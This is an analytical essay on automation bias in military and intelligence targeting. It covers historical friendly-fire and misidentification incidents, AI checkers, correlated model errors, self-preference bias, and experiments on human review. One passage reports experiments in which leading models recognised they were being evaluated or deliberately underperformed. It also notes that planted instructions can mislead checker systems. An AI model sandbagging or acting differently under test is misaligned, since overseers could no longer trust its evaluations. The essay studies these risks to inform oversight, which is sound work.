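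*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by a US Navy historian, gives another possible cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he received a correct answer about the jet rather than the airliner. The 1988 investigators instead thought that the operator might have confused altitude with range.

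One officer on the Vincennes called out that the aircraft labeled an F-14 might be a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the label stayed. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, Commander David Carlson judged the aircraft to be civilian, partly because his own radar showed a gradual climb. His judgment was more valuable than the officer's because it drew on a separate radar, but Rogers never heard it. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass it on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

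The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the decision, while General George Crist of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and Kahn repeats the claim in a later article with Horowitz and Samotin. This appears to be wrong. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The system's data were correct, but the crew still had to interpret them.

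### The Patriot batteries in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed its crew of two. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's operators accepted the classification and fired in self-defence.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile partly to criteria that covered such missiles worldwide and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's descent met those criteria. Its transponder also failed to answer the battery's identification signal, probably because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning.

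The computer had already used the missing answer to classify the track, so treating it as confirmation would count the same evidence twice, like counting a copied report as a second source. The missing answer was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. If, for illustration, friendly aircraft failed to answer one time in ten, a missing answer would be at most ten times as probable from a missile as from a friendly aircraft.

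Friendly aircraft were also far more common than missiles. The board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one for every 4,500 flights. At those odds, evidence ten times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft would raise the odds that a track was a missile to only about 1 to 450. The shape of the flight path added evidence, but broad criteria weakened that evidence too.

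The crew had about one minute to decide. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew also could not see the wider air picture, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they depended on a radio relay through another battery.

After this incident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a US Army psychologist's account, describes how that safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order launched an interceptor, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

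Official findings on the two incidents differed on what was at fault. US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry, however, listed eight contributory factors. For the F/A-18, Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a military finding implicated the operators at two batteries. Hawley thinks a recommended reprimand for the officer who gave the order was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

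*Machine Failing* (2024) proposes another cause of such accidents. If a military asks operators for feedback only in final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and the interface is often confusing. This could explain both the order that unexpectedly fired missiles and the large screen on the Vincennes, which could not show altitude as it changed.

### Why no fixed rule about trust fits all three

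| Case | Machine signal | People's conclusion | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Five launches: wrong | False alarm: right | Ground radar, after some minutes |
| Vincennes | Climbing: right; military code: wrongly linked to the airliner | Descending fighter: wrong | The frigate's radar |
| Patriot, Tornado | Anti-radiation missile: wrong | The same: wrong | The wider air picture, which the crew lacked |

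An analyst cannot resolve every conflict by always trusting the machine or always trusting the person. Trusting the machine would have failed for Petrov and did fail for the Patriot crew in Kuwait. Trusting the person would not have helped that crew, who agreed with the computer, and it failed on the Vincennes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita reach a similar conclusion about the US Army and Navy. Both services had a disaster, although the Army's training and doctrine favoured the system's judgment and the Navy's favoured the sailors'.

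Rejecting every alert would also have been dangerous, because crews would have let missiles through. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, so the other nine were against real missiles.

The cases are better evidence of which checks were missing than of how often people or machines are right. They are famous because of how they ended, and nobody has a comparable list of times an officer dismissed a correct alarm or a crew prevented a mistaken launch. Misidentification remains a problem. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

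In each of the three cases, it was most useful to ask what someone could observe independently of the disputed signal. A second opinion from someone looking at the same screen is less useful, though on the Vincennes even a second look at the right screen would have shown that the reported descent was false.

### When time runs out

Sometimes people must decide before anyone can make that observation. An agency should choose the default response in advance, because a crew with one minute will do what it was trained to do. The defaults below are based on the consequences of a mistake in each use.

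| Purpose | Default while the conflict remains | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more evidence | Accept | The person directing the sensor |
| A written product | Question the claim; if the deadline arrives, report both versions | The reviewer and the reader |
| A planned strike | Block | The commander and the targeting officer |
| Raising an alert | Accept for precautions that are easy to reverse | The commander, immediately |
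| Retaliation or a first strike | Block | The commander and the warning centre |
| Immediate self-defence | Question until the last moment when defence is possible; then the commander decides | The commander and nearby units |

A planned strike can usually wait, and an analyst can nominate the target again once the conflicting signals are resolved. Waiting may let the target escape, but that risk is not evidence that the target is genuine.

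An unresolved warning may justify waking a crew or moving aircraft out of danger, but not launching missiles, because they cannot be recalled if the alarm proves false.

Self-defence is the hardest case because waiting may also kill people. Rogers declined to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away and waited until it was about ten miles away to give the order. But the extra time could help only if somebody used it to check the altitude or ask the crew of the Sides what their radar showed. If the signals still conflict at the last safe moment, the commander has to compare the expected losses from firing and from holding fire, within the rules of engagement.

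Whatever the purpose, the message should give both observations, their sources and times, and the check that would resolve the conflict. For the invented compound, it could read: "Database, 2019: military. Analyst's note, April: school. No current image." If it said only "some uncertainty remains," the commander could not judge how serious the conflict was. The commander should repeat the doubt aloud, since a raised hand does not show that he has understood it. Anyone with contrary evidence should send it, even if another unit seems better informed.

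The analyst should also tell whoever maintains the database. Otherwise, the next person to look up the compound will start again from 90 percent.

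## Handing verification to another AI system

Analysts need time to open cited reports, compare dates and look for a second observation, and they can run out of it when a system nominates hundreds of targets a day. An agency can give some of this work to another AI system, a checker. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, an essay on intelligence forecasting, describes a tool called REASON that already checks facts in reports drafted by people. Whether a checker can also verify a machine-generated assessment depends on what it has to check and whether it would make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the assessment.

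### Which checks to delegate

An agency can reasonably delegate a check if it meets four conditions:

- The check has a clear right answer.
- Someone can find the checker's errors later.
- The agency can afford the errors that the checker misses.
- The checker draws on different evidence from the first system.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts tasks by similar properties. One is verifiability, meaning how difficult and resource-intensive it is to validate the result. A mathematical proof can come from an untrusted source because anyone can check it, while open-ended research needs either a trusted delegate or intensive oversight. Another is reversibility. Deleting a database needs stricter control than flagging an entry in it because deletion is harder to undo. The paper's list does not include independent evidence, which matters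 especially for verification because a check that repeats the original mistake won't catch it.

| Check | Is there a clear answer? | Can someone find errors later? | Delegate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited report exists and contains the quotation | Yes | Yes, by opening the report | Yes |
| The cited passage supports the claim | Usually | Yes, by reading the passage | Yes, if people recheck a sample |
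| The building still has its listed use | Yes | Sometimes, from a new image | Only if the checker has a newer source |
| An adversary intends to attack | Yes, but it is hidden | Sometimes, and often too late | No |

Checking a claim against its citation meets most of the conditions. Ordinary search software can check whether a quotation appears in a report, and it won't share a language model's misreadings. Deciding whether the passage supports the claim takes more judgment. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, the language model that did most of the checking agreed with people on only 76 percent of a sample. But an analyst can settle any disputed case by reading the passage. The checking system also has to read the original report, because if it relied on the first system's notes, it would repeat any mistakes in them.

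Whether an agency can tolerate a missed error depends on how the assessment will be used. A citation error in a background paper may require only a correction, while the same error in a strike nomination could kill people. The agency might therefore let an AI checker approve citations for the paper but not for the strike nomination.

Judging an adversary's intent is much harder to delegate. Outsiders cannot look up what a government intends, and later events may not reveal it. If a predicted attack never comes, the prediction may have been wrong, the leader may have changed his mind, or the alert may have deterred him, so the agency cannot reliably count a checker's errors. The checker will also usually have the same reports as the first system, and a missed threat could mean a surprise attack.

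Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, has said that determining intent remains up to people, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. Her statement describes policy and is not evidence that people judge intent better than AI does. An AI checker can still help verify the facts used to judge intent, such as whether an intercept mentions fuel deliveries or whether two reports of troop movements describe the same convoy.

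An article on AI assurance in The Cipher Brief warns that a tool connected to an archive may read sources that its user has no permission to see, then reveal them in a summary. A citation checker can reduce this risk by returning only a verdict and a passage number. But a planted document or hidden instruction that misleads the first system can also mislead the checker.

### What a shared database does to the error count

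In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 assessments, and 50 of them contain an error. A checker that catches 90 percent of errors finds 45 and misses 5.

Now suppose that 20 of the 50 errors come from an outdated database that both systems use. The checker compares those 20 assessments with the database, finds that they match and passes them all. It catches 27 of the other 30 errors, so 23 remain. In both cases it also wrongly flags 38 of the 950 sound assessments (4 percent).

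| | No shared errors | 20 errors from a shared database |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 45 | 27 |
| Errors left | 5 | 23 |
| False alarms | 38 | 38 |
| Share of flags that are right | 54% | 42% |
| Share of unflagged assessments that are right | 99.5% | 97.5% |

The difference in the last row is enough to change a decision. With the invented losses for a strike, the threshold for accepting a nomination was 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the quality of any further check. An unflagged assessment passes that threshold if the systems share no errors and fails it if they share the database, but the entry looks the same to the analyst in both cases.

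A vendor's test might not reveal the problem. If the test contained no errors from the database, the vendor could truthfully report that the checker catches 90 percent of errors, although it catches only 54 percent of those in this batch.

Adding a second checker of the same quality that relied on the same database would remove only about three more errors and could add another 36 false alarms. Giving the original checker a current land register might help much more. If it then also caught 90 percent of the database errors, only five errors would remain.

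### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying the checker from a different company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, their wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a comparison of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

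Models shared more errors if they had the same developer or architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, yet they chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures do not mean an agency should choose a weak checker. A more accurate checker makes fewer errors overall, so it may miss fewer mistakes even if it shares a larger proportion of its errors with the model it checks. Some of the agreement may also come from faults in the questions. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error.

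The problem persists in models newer than those Kim and colleagues tested. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a legal question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent, but the vote could not identify which one. Analysts therefore have good reason to question an assessment when models disagree, but little reason to accept it just because they agree.

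In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models were all wrong on the same question. If every model is wrong on 5 percent of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95 percent of the time. Estimates of how often all the models fail were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low when based on how closely the errors of pairs of models matched. An agency that tests its systems two at a time could badly underestimate how often they all fail.

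On a set of difficult science questions, at least one model was almost always right when the models could choose from a list, but sometimes all of them failed when they had to write their own answers. Part of the reason may be that one of 67 models can easily pick the right option by luck. Most intelligence assessments have no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of checkers look safer than it is.

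Forecasting is closer to an analyst's work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation was almost the same, at 0.78, without the questions whose answers may have leaked into the models' training data.

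If three forecasters have equally large errors that average zero, averaging their forecasts cuts the mean squared error by about 15 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 53 percent when the correlation is 0.2. GPT-4o is an old model, so the correlation may differ for current models.

Using a different model therefore only partly makes up for a lack of different evidence. For the building with the 2019 lease record, a less capable model that has the current register can find an error that the best available model would miss if it had only the old entry.

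### Models as judges of their own work

Using the same model to write and check an assessment creates another problem, because many models rate their own answers too highly, a tendency called self-preference bias. *UDA* (2025) compared the ratings models gave their own answers with the ratings from other models. On one widely used set of questions, the difference ranged from −38 to +90 percent, so some models underrated themselves while others greatly overrated themselves. On the paper's own questions, it ranged from −21 to +56 percent.

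*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because the text is better, so a high rating is not always a sign of bias. Comparing the model's ratings with those of other models only partly settles the question, because the other models have biases too. The best comparison is with cases whose answers people have established separately.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' multiple-choice answers, then compared the marks with the true results. Each marking model gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Some marking models inflated the scores of models from their own company especially strongly. Having one model check another from the same company may therefore leave much of the bias in place.

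Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they could not recognise a right answer to a question they had got wrong. An agency that uses an old, cheap model to check a new one should therefore expect false alarms. The effect should be smaller when the checker can consult the source instead of relying on its own knowledge.

Hiding which model wrote an answer does not reliably stop an AI checker from favouring its own work. *UDA* found that large models tended to favour their own answers when the answers were anonymous, and that showing the real names reduced this bias in large models but increased it in smaller ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that labels can shift a verdict in either direction. An agency should test its checker with and without names before deciding whether to show them.

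The same paper reviews evidence that judges favour answers because of their position in a list, their length or their tone, and that other opinions can sway them. It is therefore safer to ask the checker whether one passage supports one claim than whether a long assessment is good. If the checker has to compare two versions, it should do so twice, once in each order. The agency should not tell it that a previous reviewer approved the assessment. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores reducing self-preference by changing the style of answers or the data used in the last stage of training, but an agency that buys a finished model can usually change only the style.

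### Where the comparison with a human expert holds

Martin's article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* starts from the fact that decision-makers already delegate work to intelligence services to reduce uncertainty and gain a competitive advantage. A policymaker cannot attend another government's private deliberations, and a military planner cannot observe an enemy's missiles firsthand. Intelligence officers recruit sources, take satellite photographs and intercept messages for them, then process the results in ways that these customers cannot.

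An analyst who uses an AI checker is in some respects like one who relies on a human expert. She delegates because she cannot read everything, and she has to judge the checker mainly by its record. She also has to explain what she wants, because an AI system, like a human expert, may follow the wording of a request and miss its purpose. If she asks only whether each claim matches its citation, the checker may pass a claim that accurately quotes a report that has since been recalled.

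Tomašev and colleagues describe another similarity, the "authority gradient". In aviation and medicine, junior staff sometimes keep quiet because a colleague has more experience or a higher rank. Commander Carlson's deference to the Vincennes was similar. A language model may also fail to challenge a request, because training has made it tend to agree with users and follow instructions.

The analyst can open 50 citations and see whether the checker judged them correctly, whereas Martin's policymaker can't attend the foreign cabinet meeting to see whether the report about it was right. She loses this advantage when she delegates something she could not have judged herself, such as a pattern drawn from several thousand buildings.

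Relying on an AI checker is riskier than relying on a human expert. People often judge expertise from clear arguments and confident language, but a model can produce both when it is wrong. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Consulting a second model also adds less than consulting a second person if the models' errors are as closely correlated as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found.

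A blind spot in an AI checker can affect every case in the agency on the same day, not just the cases one human expert handles. A human expert may also object to a pointless task, and would probably point out that a building had burned down if asked to confirm its lease. Tomašev and colleagues argue that current models tend to carry out any request that does not break a firm rule, so errors can spread down a chain of AI systems. They want models to stop and ask a person when the context makes a permitted request ambiguous.

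The motives of human experts and AI checkers are harder to compare. Human experts can deceive their employers, which is why intelligence agencies investigate the people they hire. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current AI systems arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite controlled experiments in which leading models recognised that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed. A checker may therefore behave differently in use than in tests. A background investigation cannot address this, so the agency has to keep testing the checker on real work, with known errors mixed in.

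People who assign verification to an AI system remain responsible for what it approves, so they have to decide how much it may do without them. They can transfer responsibility to a human expert, because the agency can ask her to explain a bad decision, retrain her or dismiss her. The agency can change or remove an AI checker, but the checker cannot be held responsible.

### Three grants of authority

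An agency can let a checker only flag assessments, let it stop them as well, or let it clear them without a person. A stopped assessment is one that the checker has questioned, so nobody may use it until a person has reviewed it. In the invented batch with the shared database, the three grants would work as follows:

| | Flag only | Stop but not clear | Clear without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments a person must review | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65 |
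| Sound assessments the checker holds up | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Errors accepted with no human review | 0 | 0 | 23 |

#### Flag only

A checker that can only flag claims does little direct harm if it is wrong. It can direct a reviewer to the weakest claim in each assessment, and the agency can learn how reliable it is by comparing its flags with the reviewer's decisions. It is therefore sensible to limit any new checker to flagging at first, and right to keep that limit permanently for questions such as intent.

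The weakness of using a checker to flag assessments is that a busy reviewer can ignore the flags. She may also start to treat an assessment without a flag as safe. The checker would then be clearing assessments in practice, although nobody gave it that authority. The screen should at least distinguish "checked, no problem found" from "not checked", because a failed checker also produces no flags.

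#### Stop but not clear

A checker that can block an assessment makes it harder for a hurried reviewer to pass a flagged error. This suits a planned strike, because holding up a sound target nomination usually does less harm than attacking the wrong building, and a person can release the nomination after checking the evidence. The checker should give a specific reason, such as "the only record of this building's use dates from 2019", so that the reviewer knows what to look for.

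In the invented batch, 38 of the 65 stops are mistaken. If most stops are mistaken, reviewers may begin to lift them without checking, especially under time pressure. The agency can limit this by letting the checker stop an assessment only for faults it identifies accurately, and having it flag the rest.

Letting an AI checker block an assessment is far more dangerous when the assessment warns of an attack. A checker that wrongly blocked 4 percent of true warnings could delay one when minutes mattered. It should only flag possible problems, and the warning should reach the commander with the flag attached. An agency might let the system send warnings straight to the commander if they would prompt only precautions that are easy to reverse, because wrongly passing on a warning is then often the safer mistake.

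#### Clear without a person

The case for automatic clearing is mainly that it is faster and frees people's attention. DiMolfetta reports that Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has said the agency has to move fast and be aggressive with new technology. If each review took six minutes (an invented figure), reviewing 1,000 assessments would take 100 hours, while reviewing only the 65 flagged ones would take six and a half. People could spend the time saved on difficult cases, which might prevent more errors than a quick look at everything.

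The value of automatic clearance depends on what human reviewers would have found. If they would have caught 10 of the 23 errors that the checker missed, automatic clearance would save about nine hours of work for each additional error accepted. That could be worthwhile when sorting news reports by topic, but few people would accept it for military strikes.

Attention is also much scarcer for some tasks than for others. Nobody can review billions of objects detected in satellite images. But about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts could spend half an hour, again an invented figure, on each of the roughly 340 targets a day that US forces struck in Iran. Maven saved far more labour than that in the army exercises. Limited attention is therefore a strong reason to clear detections automatically, but a weak reason to clear strikes that way.

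Tomašev and colleagues add that when a task has serious consequences, the cost of monitoring an AI system closely may make a person the cheaper choice. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that reward speed can gradually make restraint and deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the harm rarely appears as an immediate error. An agency could therefore see faster output for months before noticing that its analysts had stopped questioning the evidence.

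*CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows* reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, wants AI "co-workers" on all analytic platforms to help draft assessments and find patterns, while officers would still make the final judgment. The agency has also produced what the article calls its first autonomous intelligence report. The plan does not rule out having an AI checker clear some of the facts behind an officer's judgment.

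The checker's authority can be set separately for each kind of claim. For the two-storey building, the checker could clear the statement that the cited image dates from 4 May. It could block the claim that a brigade staff had moved in, because it has no source. It could flag the lease as seven years old and leave an analyst to decide whether the age matters.

#### When to withdraw the authority

Before letting a checker clear anything, the agency should test it on known errors of every important kind, including errors from databases the agency trusts. If the checker catches 90 of 100 such errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate is roughly 82 to 95 percent. The agency also needs records that let people find mistakes the checker makes after testing. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes a searchable log of each step in an analysis, including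 the alternatives considered. For a checker, the log should also contain the model version, the sources the checker opened and its verdict on each claim.

The Cipher Brief's article on AI assurance recommends setting clear thresholds for pausing, restricting or removing a tool. In the invented example, people could recheck 100 randomly chosen assessments that the checker had cleared, and pause automatic clearing if they found two or more errors. This rule would cause an unnecessary pause after about one batch in ten if the systems shared no errors, and would catch the problem in about seven batches in ten if they shared the outdated database. But the reviewers need to use other evidence, because if they rely on the same database they will miss its 20 errors, as the checker did.

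## How well people catch machine errors

Most of the arrangements described so far end with a person reviewing what the machines have passed, so their safety depends on how often that person notices a mistake. Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to overlook something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Experiments with soldiers and cadets have mostly measured errors of commission, and participants showed less blind trust than many critics of military AI expected.

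### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The most detailed results come from the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets at the US Army's officer academy to take part, and 236 completed the survey, which typically took 12 minutes. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from a study by Horowitz and Kahn, published in 2024, that gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

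Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten timed trials, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most trials, participants gave a first answer and then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

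In the five harder trials, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by looking. The main analysis therefore covers only the easier trials with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |
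| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The first two percentages are low partly because their denominators, 516 and 1,592 trials, appear to include every easier trial with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The cadets completed 2,360 trials, half of them easier, and 44 percent of all trials came with AI advice, which gives about 519 easier trials with advice, close to the 516. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the rates roughly doubled to 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

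Even these rates understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include participants who had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing it. Among those whose first answer was right, the share who switched must have been higher.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If about half of the 516 cadet trials had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned it down nearly 90 percent of the time. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even if it was already right. A cadet who answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the algorithm agreed would then be counted as rejecting its advice. If cadets were right as often as in practice, such cases would make up about 200 of the 229.

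The remaining cadets kept a wrong answer after receiving correct advice, but this is also weak evidence of algorithm aversion. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the adviser. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong advice misled cadets less often than civilians, but it only weakly supports the paper's other conclusion, that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice.

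### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training may have helped, though they say the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. The civilians responded almost equally to all four kinds of adviser.

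The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the civilians in 2022, when few people had used a modern chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of AI. Their statistical model supports this, since a person's background in AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. But three more years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have made anyone more careful, including civilians, and only a new civilian sample could rule this out.

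Another possible explanation is that many of the civilians were guessing. They scored 52 percent in practice, about what chance would produce with two possible answers. Some may not have understood the task or tried very hard, and a person who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to someone else's advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of ability. An agency should therefore be cautious about attributing the difference to a course on AI. Teaching analysts to read images well may protect them at least as much, because it gives them a judgment of their own to compare with the machine's answer.

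The larger 2024 study suggests that ending training too early is risky. Its 9,000 participants were most prone to automation bias when they knew a little about AI, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A larger study used a task much closer to real targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used for targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study's two experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage.

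In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when expected civilian harm was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

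The results show whom people trusted, but not how well they caught errors. A reviewer who refuses the machine's nominations more often will prevent some mistaken strikes but also some sound ones, and her approval rate alone doesn't show which effect is larger. The participants' caution was also not necessarily a mistake. If they thought the system was less reliable than an officer, or that nobody could question it about its sources, it was reasonable to demand more from it before risking civilian lives.

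The effect of explanations is also hard to judge. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. This helps if the explanation lets a reviewer check the evidence. But an explanation can also raise approval of a wrong nomination, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. An agency that adds explanations should therefore test them on both right and wrong nominations. If approval rises equally for both, the explanations are making the system more persuasive without helping reviewers find its mistakes.

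### Australian cadets and mislabelled objects

AI made no detectable difference in a third set of experiments. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy control of a simulated remote weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who was approaching friendly troops. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

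The researchers varied what the stranger carried, such as a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and correct or incorrect labels like those of a computer-vision system. Incorrect labels did not lead to more wrong decisions, and correct labels did not lead to fewer. This suggests that the trainees neither trusted the labels blindly nor used them well, apparently because they were confident enough in what they could see for themselves.

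With 81 people making 12 decisions each, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The trainees also had a clear advantage over most analysts because they could see the labelled object on the screen. An analyst who reads that a building is "probably a headquarters" cannot check the claim at a glance. The result is most relevant to simple detections, like Maven's yellow boxes, and least relevant to a pattern drawn from thousands of telephone records. It is also discouraging for hopes that AI labels will prevent mistaken shootings, because trainees who ignore wrong labels may ignore correct ones too.

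### How the fear of blind trust could still be justified

Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence or consideration of research on algorithm aversion, that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets. The experiments support his complaint, but they do not contradict the Israeli officers' accounts of 20-second checks on Lavender's selections.

Those officers described a procedure as well as a state of mind, and an officer could have followed the procedure despite serious doubts about Lavender. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation's rules call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the results can be bad even if no individual is biased. Testing officers individually cannot detect this problem, because their orders cause it.

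The experiments also leave out several conditions that make errors hard to catch.

First, the experiments cannot show how a long shift affects an analyst's care. Ten aircraft in a 12-minute survey, or 12 clips of 20 seconds each, would hardly tire anyone. An analyst who reviews 50 assessments over 12 hours may be much less careful with the last than with the first.

The number of targets matters even if no analyst gets tired. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. He worries that armies that once held back partly because they lacked targets will no longer do so, and that destruction could grow even if every strike is lawful. For a reviewer, the immediate effect is that an error rate that was tolerable at the old pace produces far more mistakes at the new one.

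The West Point experiment's most serious omission may be that it didn't test rare errors. Its advice was wrong about half the time, so participants who noticed this had good reason to stay alert. An analyst who reviews 50 assessments a shift from a system that is right 99 percent of the time may see only one wrong assessment in two shifts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. People can therefore be more likely to miss the remaining errors of a better system, although they may still make fewer bad decisions overall.

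The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In intelligence work, a system might list an ammunition store but leave out the clinic next door. The analyst would see a correct claim with a working citation and nothing prompting her to look for a clinic, so even someone very good at rejecting false claims could miss the omission every time.

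None of the experiments followed people for months, either. Dobos and colleagues discuss the fear of "moral deskilling", in which people who leave hard decisions to a machine gradually lose the ability to make them. Cadets who were newly trained and had little experience with such tools could not have shown whether this happens.

### Civilian harm after Maven arrived in Somalia

Records from a real campaign cover the long shifts, high stakes and organisational pressures that experiments leave out, but the effect of AI is much harder to isolate in them. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars published an analysis by Shabibi of US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's version of the analysis, except the deaths per strike, which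 are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

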